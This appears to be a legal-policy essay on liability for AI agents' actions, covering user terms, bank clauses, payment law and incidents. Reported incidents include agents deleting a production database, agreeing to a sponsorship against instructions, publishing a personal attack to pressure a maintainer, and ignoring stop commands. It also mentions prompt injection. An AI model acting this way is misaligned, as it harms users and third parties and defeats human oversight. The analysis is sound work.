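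The duty to oversee them dates from 30 September, the day after the launch, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI evidently wrote it for the new product rather than in response to an accident.

The advertising is compatible with the terms. OpenAI requires only oversight that suits the task, so a user can let a dot watch apartment listings all night and still check its message to a landlord. Some advertised tasks include a check. In one, a dot finds that the price of a television has dropped by $300 since the user bought it, and starts a refund request "once you approve". The launch page also has a section on reviewing and approving what dots do.

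The volume of an agent's actions can make review difficult. Suppose that a dot takes 200 actions overnight and that its owner needs 30 seconds to check each one. Reviewing them all in the morning would take her an hour and forty minutes, and most would already have taken effect. She would sensibly check only a few. If one she skipped caused harm, OpenAI could point to her duty to review, and she could reply that her oversight was appropriate for tasks that looked harmless. The terms don't say how much review is enough.

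The comparison with a chief of staff also implies duties that the contract does not include. A human employee owes an employer loyalty, care and obedience. Loyal Agents found no such commitment in the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. In their contracts with businesses, OpenAI and xAI also deny being the customer's agent in the legal sense. Loyal Agents notes that a smaller company that builds a product on one of these models could still accept such duties toward its own customers.

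### Whether agent clauses go further than ordinary software terms

Most of these contract terms are standard. ConductAtlas finds liability caps on 287 of the 352 platforms it tracks (82%). Its *User Responsibility for Posted Content* reports that 297 of them (84%) have clauses making users responsible for what they post. Spreadsheet buyers have long accepted software "as is".

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* made the user responsible for "all Inputs", meaning what the user gives the software. The current version adds "and all Actions", meaning what the software does in response. According to ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Actions and User Responsibility*, none of the other 325 platforms had a matching clause in May 2026. ConductAtlas classifies clauses by machine, and Moltbook had adopted a similar clause two months earlier, so the true number was probably above zero,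 though small. By October, OpenAI and X had such clauses too.

Older account clauses made users responsible for themselves and the people they let into their accounts. These clauses also make them responsible for software that the company itself designed and can change without notice. A defender could answer that the clauses state what users had already accepted, since Anthropic's users also agree to be responsible for "all activity occurring under your Account". On this view, a user answers for an agent as she would for a colleague to whom she lent her password. The analogy fails because the colleague is not the company's product.

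The difference between disclaiming liability and making an agent's actions the user's own matters when a third party is harmed. If a spreadsheet has a bug, a disclaimer stops the user from recovering her own loss, but the fault is still in the software. If an agent sends a libellous email, a clause that makes its actions hers lets the company argue that she committed the libel. If the contract also includes an indemnity, the company can also claim its defence costs from her.

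Some agent clauses are no harsher than ordinary terms. Splunk accepts liability for defects in its AI features, which Anthropic does not do for Claude. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Splunk sells to companies that can negotiate, whereas Anthropic's consumer terms cover anyone with an individual plan. Those terms apply both when someone uses such a plan to ask Claude a question and when they use it to run Claude Code, a programming agent that can change files on their computer.

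### Banks and agents that they did not build

Banks are in a different position because a customer who gives an agent her login brings somebody else's software into the bank. CBS News reported in October 2026, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that banks had detected personal agents in customers' accounts.

JPMorgan and Bank of America announced new terms in October, and Citi, PNC and Citizens did so in the week of 18 November, according to Inteligencia (2026), *AI Agent Liability*, a commentary based on TechCrunch's reporting. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, adds that Wells Fargo's change would take effect on 24 November. Citi treats everything an outside agent does in an account as the customer's own act. If the agent leaks the customer's login or a hacker takes over the agent, the customer is responsible for what the hacker does.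 The banks say they won't reverse payments started by automated assistants, even mistaken ones.

Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, holds customers responsible even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". It also requires agents to identify themselves, to label all their traffic "clearly and deterministically", and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no system built on a language model can guarantee truthful answers. A customer can do little to ensure them, since she didn't write the agent.

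The banks have a more reasonable position than a developer who writes a similar clause. A bank didn't build the agent, can't test it and receives only what looks like a valid login. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers "to understand the risks associated with sharing banking credentials". The developer knows how often its agent fails and can make it fail less often.

Citi also exempts its own agents from the added liability. It may be accepting the risk of software it controls, as critics of the developers' clauses want developers to do, or giving customers a reason to choose its agent over a competitor's, or both. OpenAI's clause on dots has no similar exemption, although a bank's agent that works only inside the bank's own accounts has fewer ways to go wrong.

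### What a contract cannot do

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. The hotel guest scalded by an agent's boiler setting never accepted the developer's terms, so neither the cap nor the disclaimer reduces her claim. The indemnity can still change who pays. If a court orders the developer to pay her $50,000, the developer can demand that sum and its legal costs from the hotel. The developer then loses most of its financial reason to add a safeguard, even though the court held it liable. The indemnity helps the developer less if the hotel has no money, and developers would seldom recover much from an individual.

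The terms can also serve as evidence in the guest's lawsuit. The developer will present them to show that the hotel agreed to supervise the agent. The guest's lawyer can use them to show that the developer expected its agent to do things nobody intended. As in Benavides, it matters what the maker could foresee, and a developer that warns of unintended actions can hardly deny that it foresaw them.

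Consumer law limits these clauses even between the company and its user. Under a 1993 EU directive, a term that a consumer could not negotiate is not binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence, and EU law prohibits producers from contracting out of product liability. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, though courts disagree about whether software counts as goods. Anthropic acknowledges such rules, saying that some of its limits may not apply to every user.

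In the US these protections are weakest for ordinary financial loss, the kind agents are most likely to cause. Rules about how to sue weaken them further. For most users outside Europe, X sends disputes to courts in Texas and rules out class actions where the law allows it. According to ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-made summary, the terms also cap X's liability at $100 or the amount paid and shorten the time for bringing a federal claim to one year. Someone who lost $2,000 would have to sue alone, possibly far from home, for a fraction of that amount. Even a clause that a judge would strike down still protects the company if no case reaches a judge.

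### An unwanted $2,000 purchase

Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month asks an agent to buy her a laptop for no more than $800. The agent buys one for $2,000, and the shop doesn't accept returns.

If the agent is a dot, OpenAI's terms make her responsible for transactions on her behalf and require her to monitor her accounts and "promptly raise any errors" with her bank or payment provider. She can argue that a purchase at more than twice her limit wasn't on her behalf. Even if she won, the $240 cap would leave her $1,760 short.

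She has a weak claim against the shop. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. The shop received a valid order and could not have known about the $800.

Her remaining option is her bank or card company, where OpenAI's terms direct her. Two federal laws limit what people owe for unauthorised payments. Under the Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, a cardholder owes at most $50. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, a customer owes at most $50 if she reports a stolen login within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 if she is slower. She can owe more if she ignores her statements for more than 60 days. The bank has to prove that a payment was authorised, and a customer cannot sign away her rights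 under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act.

These laws protect theft victims generously, but the laptop purchase is not clearly theft. Both define an unauthorised payment as one that a *person* other than the customer makes without authority and that brings the customer no benefit. Software is not a person under either law, so the most likely reading is that the customer bought the laptop herself with a faulty tool. She also received some benefit, since she has the laptop. Neither definition depends on how far the agent strayed from its instructions, although a court could decide that it should.

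Other versions of the same $2,000 loss come out differently.

| What happened | Under the developer's or bank's terms | Under US payment law |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the wrong laptop without reading the screen | She pays | She pays |
| The agent used her saved credit card without asking | She pays | She probably pays |
| The agent sent $2,000 from her bank account by mistake | She pays | She probably pays |
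| A hacker stole her bank login from the agent's developer and took $2,000 | At Citi, she pays | The bank probably pays at least $1,950 if she reports it in time |
| A web page with hidden instructions tricked the agent into paying a criminal | She pays | Unsettled |

The bank's clause in the fourth row conflicts most directly with the law. Citi's best argument is that a customer who gives somebody else her means of access loses legal protection until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. But the customer gave her login to the agent's developer, not the hacker. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, wrote in 2021 guidance that a transfer was unauthorised if a hacker made it after obtaining the customer's login from a third party. Under the official commentary on the rules, a customer's carelessness also does not increase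 what she owes. If that is still the law, Citi's clause is unenforceable here, but it may discourage claims anyway, much as Elish thought self-blame could after an accident.

Liability is harder to assign in the fifth row. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise the one being ripped off by your AI agent is you* finds no clear answer on who is liable when hidden instructions make an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency. The payment resembles theft because a criminal caused it. It also resembles a scam in which the victim sends the money herself, because the customer had given her software permission to make payments. US law protects victims of such scams much less than victims of theft. ConductAtlas likewise concludes that nobody has clearly divided liability for unwanted agent purchases among the AI company, the payment network and the card issuer.

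OpenAI tells the user to take errors to her bank, but a bank with terms like Citi's tells her that the agent's acts are her own.

### The case for holding the user responsible

The user decides what to delegate, connects the accounts and sets the limits. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* quotes OpenAI making this argument about an earlier product: "You decide what it can access, when it should check in". The developer doesn't know whether a customer wants a $2,000 laptop. If it paid for every regretted purchase, some customers would blame the agent for their own change of mind, and the rest would cover the cost through higher prices. Herbosch's argument that well-informed buyers will pay for the safety they want also supports leaving responsibility with the user.

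The argument for making users responsible is strong when the user really does decide. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature that lets dots and other agents buy things without seeing the user's card number. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the feature requires a security check for every purchase and keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks the card and approves with her face or fingerprint, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). If she does all that and then regrets the purchase, she has no better claim than any other shopper, and OpenAI's terms describe her control accurately.

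The argument for holding the user responsible is weaker when the agent goes beyond what she allowed. If she set an $800 limit, that supports holding her responsible for an $800 purchase but, if anything, counts against doing so for a $2,000 one. Clauses like Docker's cover actions that exceed the user's permission. Defenders of these clauses usually reply that she chose to run an imperfect agent and that a cheap subscription can't insure her against everything the agent does.

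The cost of refunds depends on how often agents overstep. If one subscriber in 1,000 suffered an unwanted $2,000 purchase each year, refunding all of them would cost $2 per subscriber, out of the $240 each pays annually. At one in 20, it would cost $100 per subscriber, and the developer would have to raise its price or restrict the agent. These rates are invented, and developers are better placed than anyone to know the real ones.

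A developer could sometimes tell an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind by checking the user's written instructions. A purchase above a written limit of $800 is clearly a mistake, but an instruction like "find me a good laptop" is too vague to decide the question. A clause could therefore leave the user responsible for purchases within her written instructions and the developer responsible for those outside them. Developers might respond by making agents ask for approval more often, which would be less convenient for users but would give them the supervisory role that the terms describe.

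Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchasing to agents over time. OpenAI may write new terms when that happens, but under the present ones, a user would be as responsible for a purchase she never saw as for one she approved with her fingerprint.

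## AI agents that exceeded their instructions, and who was blamed

Companies write their terms before anything goes wrong. Four incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 show how developers, deployers and users explained themselves after an agent did something nobody had asked for.

A company that blames the user may mean that he gave the agent too much access. People can make that mistake with any powerful tool, however honestly its maker describes it. The company may instead mean that he should have caught the action because the product asks before it acts. That is fair only if the product did ask. If it didn't, the company understated the agent's autonomy.

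### The PocketOS database

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship model.

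The agent ran into a login problem and, "entirely on its own initiative", tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token, a string that lets software log in, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway's programming interface ran the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live customer database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

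The agent deleted the database too quickly for anyone to step in, so any useful check had to come before the command ran. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental businesses to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, and he spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. By Sunday, Railway's chief executive had become involved and his team had recovered the data in 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The harm was therefore about two days of disruption, much less than Crane first feared.

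Crane blamed both vendors. He had paid for the best model and written explicit safety rules, and the agent had broken them. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the principles it had violated. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, without reliable access to what caused its earlier behaviour. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company.

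Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. He was blaming both the AI, for going rogue, and the customer, for owning it. Railway also accepted some of the fault. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the company's blog, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made on Railway's website, and the company extended this to deletions made by software.

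Crane's choices contributed to the loss. When critics said he had let the agent have too much access, he answered, according to Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". He never meant the agent to use the token, but he had left it in a file that the agent could read. He also had no recent backup outside Railway, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In his defence, he had no warning of how much the token could do. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting where a token works, not what it may do there, so one made for the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

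Whether Cursor understated its agent's autonomy depends on how Crane had set approvals, which he doesn't say. Cursor's documentation page *Agent Security* tells users that terminal commands need their approval by default, that they can turn on automatic approval "if you accept the risk", and that they should never use a mode called "Run Everything". Cursor had used nearly the same wording in October 2025. The deletion was a terminal command, so on the default settings somebody should have seen it before it ran.

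| Approval setting | What happened to the command | Who was at fault for the missing check | Did Cursor understate autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On and working | Someone approved it | The user | No |
| Off, in whole or in part | It ran unseen, as Cursor had warned | Mainly the user | No |
| On but not working | It ran unseen despite the setting | Cursor | Yes |

Brinsa (2026), in the consultant's commentary *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, writes that nobody had to confirm anything, which would rule out an approved deletion. The simpler explanation is that PocketOS had switched some approvals off. In that case, Cursor described its product accurately and its user took a risk that Cursor had warned him about. A faulty setting is also plausible, since Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a "critical bug" after an agent kept running commands that its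 user had forbidden. Leib reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic answered ABC's request for comment.

Crane would still have grounds to complain about Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails", which the company says can stop commands that might destroy live systems. A user who trusted the guardrails had some reason to stop checking commands himself.

### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. One January evening he asked an agent built on Tasklet, a product of the start-up Shortwave, to arrange it, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, the agent found and texted people connected with the event and bargained at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs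 (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.

Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend. The agent cost him at most that amount, since he wanted to go and might have spent some of it anyway. He was asleep during the negotiation, so he could have prevented the deal only by setting up the agent beforehand to ask him before it sent messages or agreed to spend money.

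Andrew Lee, Shortwave's chief executive, recommends much the same arrangement. He told the newspaper that the key is a process that lets people oversee the agent's work, and suggested letting a bot draft any number of emails but not send one without checking. But his company had told customers in its launch post that the agent "doesn't need you to be present" (Tasklet, 2025). On Product Hunt's *Tasklet* page, the makers contrasted it with ChatGPT and promised that it would be "handling tasks while you sleep".

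Shortwave therefore didn't understate Tasklet's autonomy when it sold the product. The advertisement was accurate, since the agent did act while its user slept. Shortwave would be understating that autonomy only if it used Lee's advice to argue that Tasklet was a supervised product and Heyneman had failed to supervise it. Heyneman could cite the launch post in response.

Heyneman was careless too. He let software negotiate for him overnight and relied on an instruction to keep it within bounds, but instructions to agents can fail. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes a Meta researcher, Summer Yue, who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. It kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, until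 she shut the program down herself. A spending limit built into the software would have protected Heyneman better than a sentence in his request, but he could use one only if Shortwave offered it.

Kyle Wild, an engineer in Berkeley who lets an agent text his friends and pay his parking tickets, compares agents' mistakes with those of human employees. The comparison supports making users pay for their agents' mistakes, as employers pay for their employees', but it fits less well when an agent breaks its instructions. A human assistant who made this deal against orders would owe Heyneman compensation, but Shortwave's contract terms would hinder any claim against it.

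### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) recounts, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. The code was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the proposal because, according to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him.

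In the post, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and used personal information it had found about him online. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), he describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. In a follow-up, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that a major news outlet had published false information about him, apparently invented by another AI system retelling the story.

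The agent's operator was unknown at first, and Shambaugh considered whether a person had prompted the attack or the agent had acted alone. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, and he apologised to Shambaugh.

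If that is true, the operator's own negligence explains most of the harm. The agent worked through OpenClaw, free software that anyone can download and modify, and experts had warned that it was unpredictable. No company had promised him that the agent would ask before publishing. The Decoder reports that he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept his files and accounts out of its reach but did not protect the strangers it wrote about. He could have required the agent to submit its blog posts for approval, which would have taken him a few minutes a day.

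The experiment was meant to test this agent's autonomy, so no one understated it, but the operator may have overstated it. If he asked for the attack, it was his doing, and the story of an agent acting alone hides that. The agent's instructions and logs could show whether he asked for it, but he controls them.

### The Amazon outage

The December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, involved the company's own coding agent, Kiro. Huang writes that Amazon had set its engineers a target of 80% for weekly use of its AI coding tool. Some weeks later, while dealing with a problem, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. The outage lasted 13 hours. Huang does not give its cost or the number of customers affected.

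The engineers had authorised Kiro to help them write code, but Huang argues that nobody authorised it to judge that wiping a live environment was the right repair. People authorise tasks in ordinary language but approve the software's commands one at a time, and the harm shows up only in the combined result. Huang writes that a record could show 47 approvals and nothing about what they lead to. This weakens any company's claim that its product gets approval before acting. An engineer who clicks "yes" to a command whose effect she can't see has supervised the agent only formally.

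Amazon reportedly called the outage user error. That may be right about access, because an agent can delete a live environment only if someone has given it permission or failed to restrict its access. But access doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon's explanation would be more convincing if an engineer had seen and approved the command, which Huang's account doesn't establish either way. Without that fact, nobody can tell whether Amazon understated Kiro's autonomy.

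Blaming the user does little for Amazon's legal position. Amazon built the agent, deployed it and employed the engineers, so it answers to its cloud customers whether the agent or an engineer made the mistake. Blaming the user does protect the reputation of Kiro, which Amazon also sells to other developers. The engineer bears the blame, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. Amazon had pressed staff to use Kiro, and it decided which permissions she could give the agent and whether a second person had to confirm a deletion.

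Fortune (2026) cites Amazon's recent trouble with AI coding as a sign that large companies with old, complicated systems will find it harder than start-ups to benefit from such tools, because one bad change can reach millions of customers. That risk is a reason for extra checks at Amazon, and the company is in a better position to add them than any single engineer.

### "The agent acted on its own" and California's AB 316

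A defendant can also make the opposite excuse, that the agent acted by itself and no person is to blame. Cooper's word "rogue" hints at this excuse, as does the matplotlib operator's story. It became more tempting in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found that nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent did this without instructions.

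California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes the law as barring autonomy as a "standalone defense" and notes that it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can argue that someone else was at fault.

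If a car-rental business sued PocketOS in California over its lost Saturday, AB 316 would bar PocketOS, as the agent's user, from defending itself with Crane's statement that the agent acted entirely on its own initiative. PocketOS could still argue that Cursor and Railway share the blame, as most of Crane's post does. Cursor would face the same bar as a developer. If Railway were sued, AB 316 probably wouldn't stop it from arguing that the agent acted on its own, because Railway only hosted the data. But a hosting company sued over its own missing safeguards would gain little from pointing out that the command came from somebody else's software.

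Operators may still be able to blame the agent by arguing that its behaviour was unforeseeable. The matplotlib operator couldn't simply plead that his agent wrote the post, but he could use much the same evidence to plead that no reasonable person would have expected a coding agent to attack a stranger. Yao mentions other scholars' reply that courts can ask whether an agent's misbehaviour was foreseeable in general, without requiring anyone to have predicted its particular form. On that approach the operator would probably lose, because he had connected an unpredictable program to a public blog. Yao thinks this helps to show that someone owed a duty of care, but not how to split the fault between several parties.

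Under AB 316, a company can't defend itself by saying its agent acted alone, but it can still say that its product is an assistant and the customer failed to supervise it, because that defence blames another person. This may give companies a small extra reason to understate autonomy. Courts should respond by asking for evidence that the customer had a real chance to supervise. Companies should still be allowed to mention a customer's carelessness, since it is sometimes the true explanation.

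### The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to the "anthropomorphizing" of AI agents and promised to keep doing so as long as he is chairman. According to Brinsa, he argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what should happen to the tool. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. He wants to rely on the FTC's existing powers, and he suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers.

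Ferguson's description doesn't fit PocketOS well. Crane asked for a routine task in a test environment, and nobody told the agent to delete anything. Brinsa describes the case better, saying that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access that people had left open to it. Ferguson can still be right that the software is not a party who deserves blame, but that doesn't mean the software did as it was told.

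Ferguson's position could also help a company that understates autonomy. If an agent is just a tool, blame naturally falls on its user. He was criticising AI companies, and seems to have meant that they can't blame their products, but a company's lawyer could quote the same remarks against a customer.

Ferguson's record suggests when he would hold an AI provider liable. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. He argued that a provider isn't liable for offering a product that people could use to deceive, unless it knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. In the same dissent, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

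DoNotPay had exaggerated its product. The same reasoning could apply to a company that falsely promised that its agent asks before acting, because it would also be deceiving consumers about what they had bought. That is an extrapolation from Ferguson's record, and Brinsa stresses that no rule, statute or court decision backs his remarks in Austin.

### Yao's test, applied to PocketOS

AB 316 and Ferguson both reject the idea that the agent is to blame, without specifying which person or company should pay. Yao proposes that courts decide this by reading the log of what the user asked and what the agent did, then classifying the step that caused the harm rather than the whole incident or the product.

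In **tool use**, the person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defects and warnings applies.

In **joint planning**, the person usually sets a goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares the agent to an outside contractor, so the user generally isn't liable for its methods. An agent can't pay damages as a contractor can, so Yao would hold liable the developer or deployer that gave it dangerous powers without limits. Joint planning also covers a person who carries out an AI's recommendations, such as a lawyer who files a brief with invented cases. Liability then depends on how clearly the system signalled its uncertainty and whether the lawyer checked.

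In **drift**, the agent has stopped serving the person's goal. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, which the law calls a "frolic" and for which the employer isn't liable. The user likewise isn't liable, and the developer faces strict liability for a defective design.

Yao's four cases don't include PocketOS, but Crane's account is detailed enough to try the test on it.

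| What the log should show | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Did a person set a goal? | Yes, a routine task in the test environment |
| Do the agent's steps connect that goal to the harmful act, as means to an end? | Apparently yes, because it deleted the volume to clear a login problem that was in its way |
| Was the act within the agent's stated role and permissions? | Disputed, because the token allowed it but Crane's rules and the token's purpose did not |
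| Did the act cross a high-risk line without confirmation? | Yes, on the published accounts, since it destroyed live data that other businesses relied on |

On these answers, the deletion counts as joint planning, even if Crane would hardly feel that he had planned it. Yao treats a forbidden means to a permitted goal as joint planning, and uses "drift" only for an agent that pursues a new aim. Yao also classes the Davos sponsorship as joint planning, because it was a way into the event Heyneman wanted to attend. In the matplotlib case, the operator authorised coding and blogging, but the agent moved towards drift when it responded to the rejection of its proposal with a personal attack.

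The PocketOS result points towards the companies that could have required a check before the deletion, most obviously Cursor and Railway. As the deployer, PocketOS may also owe something to its rental customers. Under Yao's approach, a user's informed, specific choice to run an agent without approvals would increase their share of the fault, but it would not excuse a design that allows serious legal consequences without any further check. If Crane had switched approvals off, Cursor could use that to reduce its own share, but perhaps not to zero.

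Yao's distinction between joint planning and drift is hard to apply. Agents record reasons for most of what they do, and a login problem connects the deletion to the task only because the agent treated deletion as a repair. Judges could disagree about whether a bad enough repair was drift or joint planning. The distinction matters because a finding of drift removes the user from the case altogether.

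The contractor comparison is also weaker for losses like Heyneman's. He lost only money, which product liability mostly doesn't cover, so he might recover nothing from a developer even under a test that favours him.

The test also depends on whoever keeps the log. The same problem arose in the dispute over Tesla's crash data in Benavides. To address it, Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and presume against the party that controlled them. In the matplotlib case, that party is an anonymous hobbyist, who may have less to fear from such a presumption because he is hard to sue.

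Yao's categories don't depend on the product's label. Tool use requires a person to control the agent step by step, so a company couldn't put its agent in that category by calling it an assistant. Cursor's statement that commands need approval would matter only if the log showed that someone had been asked for approval.

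## Court rulings on Workday, SCHUFA and Perplexity

Yao's test is only a proposal, but courts have already ruled on companies that described their software as serving someone else's decision. Workday, which sells hiring software, attributed the decision to the employers who buy it; SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, to the banks that receive its scores; and Perplexity, which makes an AI shopping agent, to the shopper. Courts rejected the argument from Workday and SCHUFA but have so far accepted it from Perplexity.

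### Workday and the employers who hire

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had much the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

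Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that federal laws against hiring discrimination didn't cover it. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Mobley then argued in an amended complaint that Workday was the employers' agent. He used "agent" in its older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf, and he meant the company, not its software.

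In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this theory plausible. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that a third party is itself liable if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Rejecting candidates or passing them on to an interview is such a function, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday's tools.

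Lin found it irrelevant whether a person or a program reads the résumés. Earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out. In one of those cases, an outside company ran an employer's retirement benefits using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, that company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

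Her ruling did not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do, because they recommend some candidates and reject others instead of applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way". Workday's website supported the allegation by offering to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" ("dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for deciding what happens to an application).

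At a hearing, Lin also described a vendor that secretly builds its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew about this. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for deliberate discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". She added that customers did not appear to control Workday's tools tightly, so making Workday liable would do something that making employers liable would not. If a model is biased, a customer can stop buying it but has to rely on Workday to fix it.

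Employers gain little from the ruling, because they remain responsible for hiring they delegate. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, much as California's AB 316 bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously.

At this stage a judge has to assume that the complaint's factual claims are true, but some of them will need more support. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a machine made the decision, but it doesn't show whose criteria the machine applied. An employer might have told the software to reject anyone without a certain licence, in which case Workday would look more like the spreadsheet's maker.

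The 100 rejections are also hard to interpret without knowing how other applicants fared. If a well-qualified applicant has a 10% chance of passing each screening, the probability of failing 100 independent screenings is about 1 in 38,000. With a 3% chance of passing each one, that probability rises to about 1 in 21. The screenings may not have been independent, though. Mobley argues that one biased system rejected him repeatedly, and testing that would require Workday's data on comparable applicants.

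Lin dismissed several of Mobley's claims, finding that Workday was not an employment agency, since it doesn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had offered no facts to show that Workday meant to discriminate. She also dismissed a California claim that Workday had helped its customers discriminate, but let him try again. She allowed his federal disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

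In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over forty could join. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd" because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead.

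The collective now has about 15,000 members. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up into individual suits, and according to Mills the hearing is on 9 March 2027. Members of a collective have to be in similar situations, so it could matter how far each employer configured its own screening. Workday similarly argued in 2024 that its tools varied from customer to customer, and Lin answered that Mobley had plausibly alleged a common component. If the evidence shows that employers' settings explain most of the rejections, Workday will have a better case for splitting up the group and for arguing that employers make the decisions. Nobody has yet proved at trial that the software discriminated.

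### SCHUFA and the bank that lends

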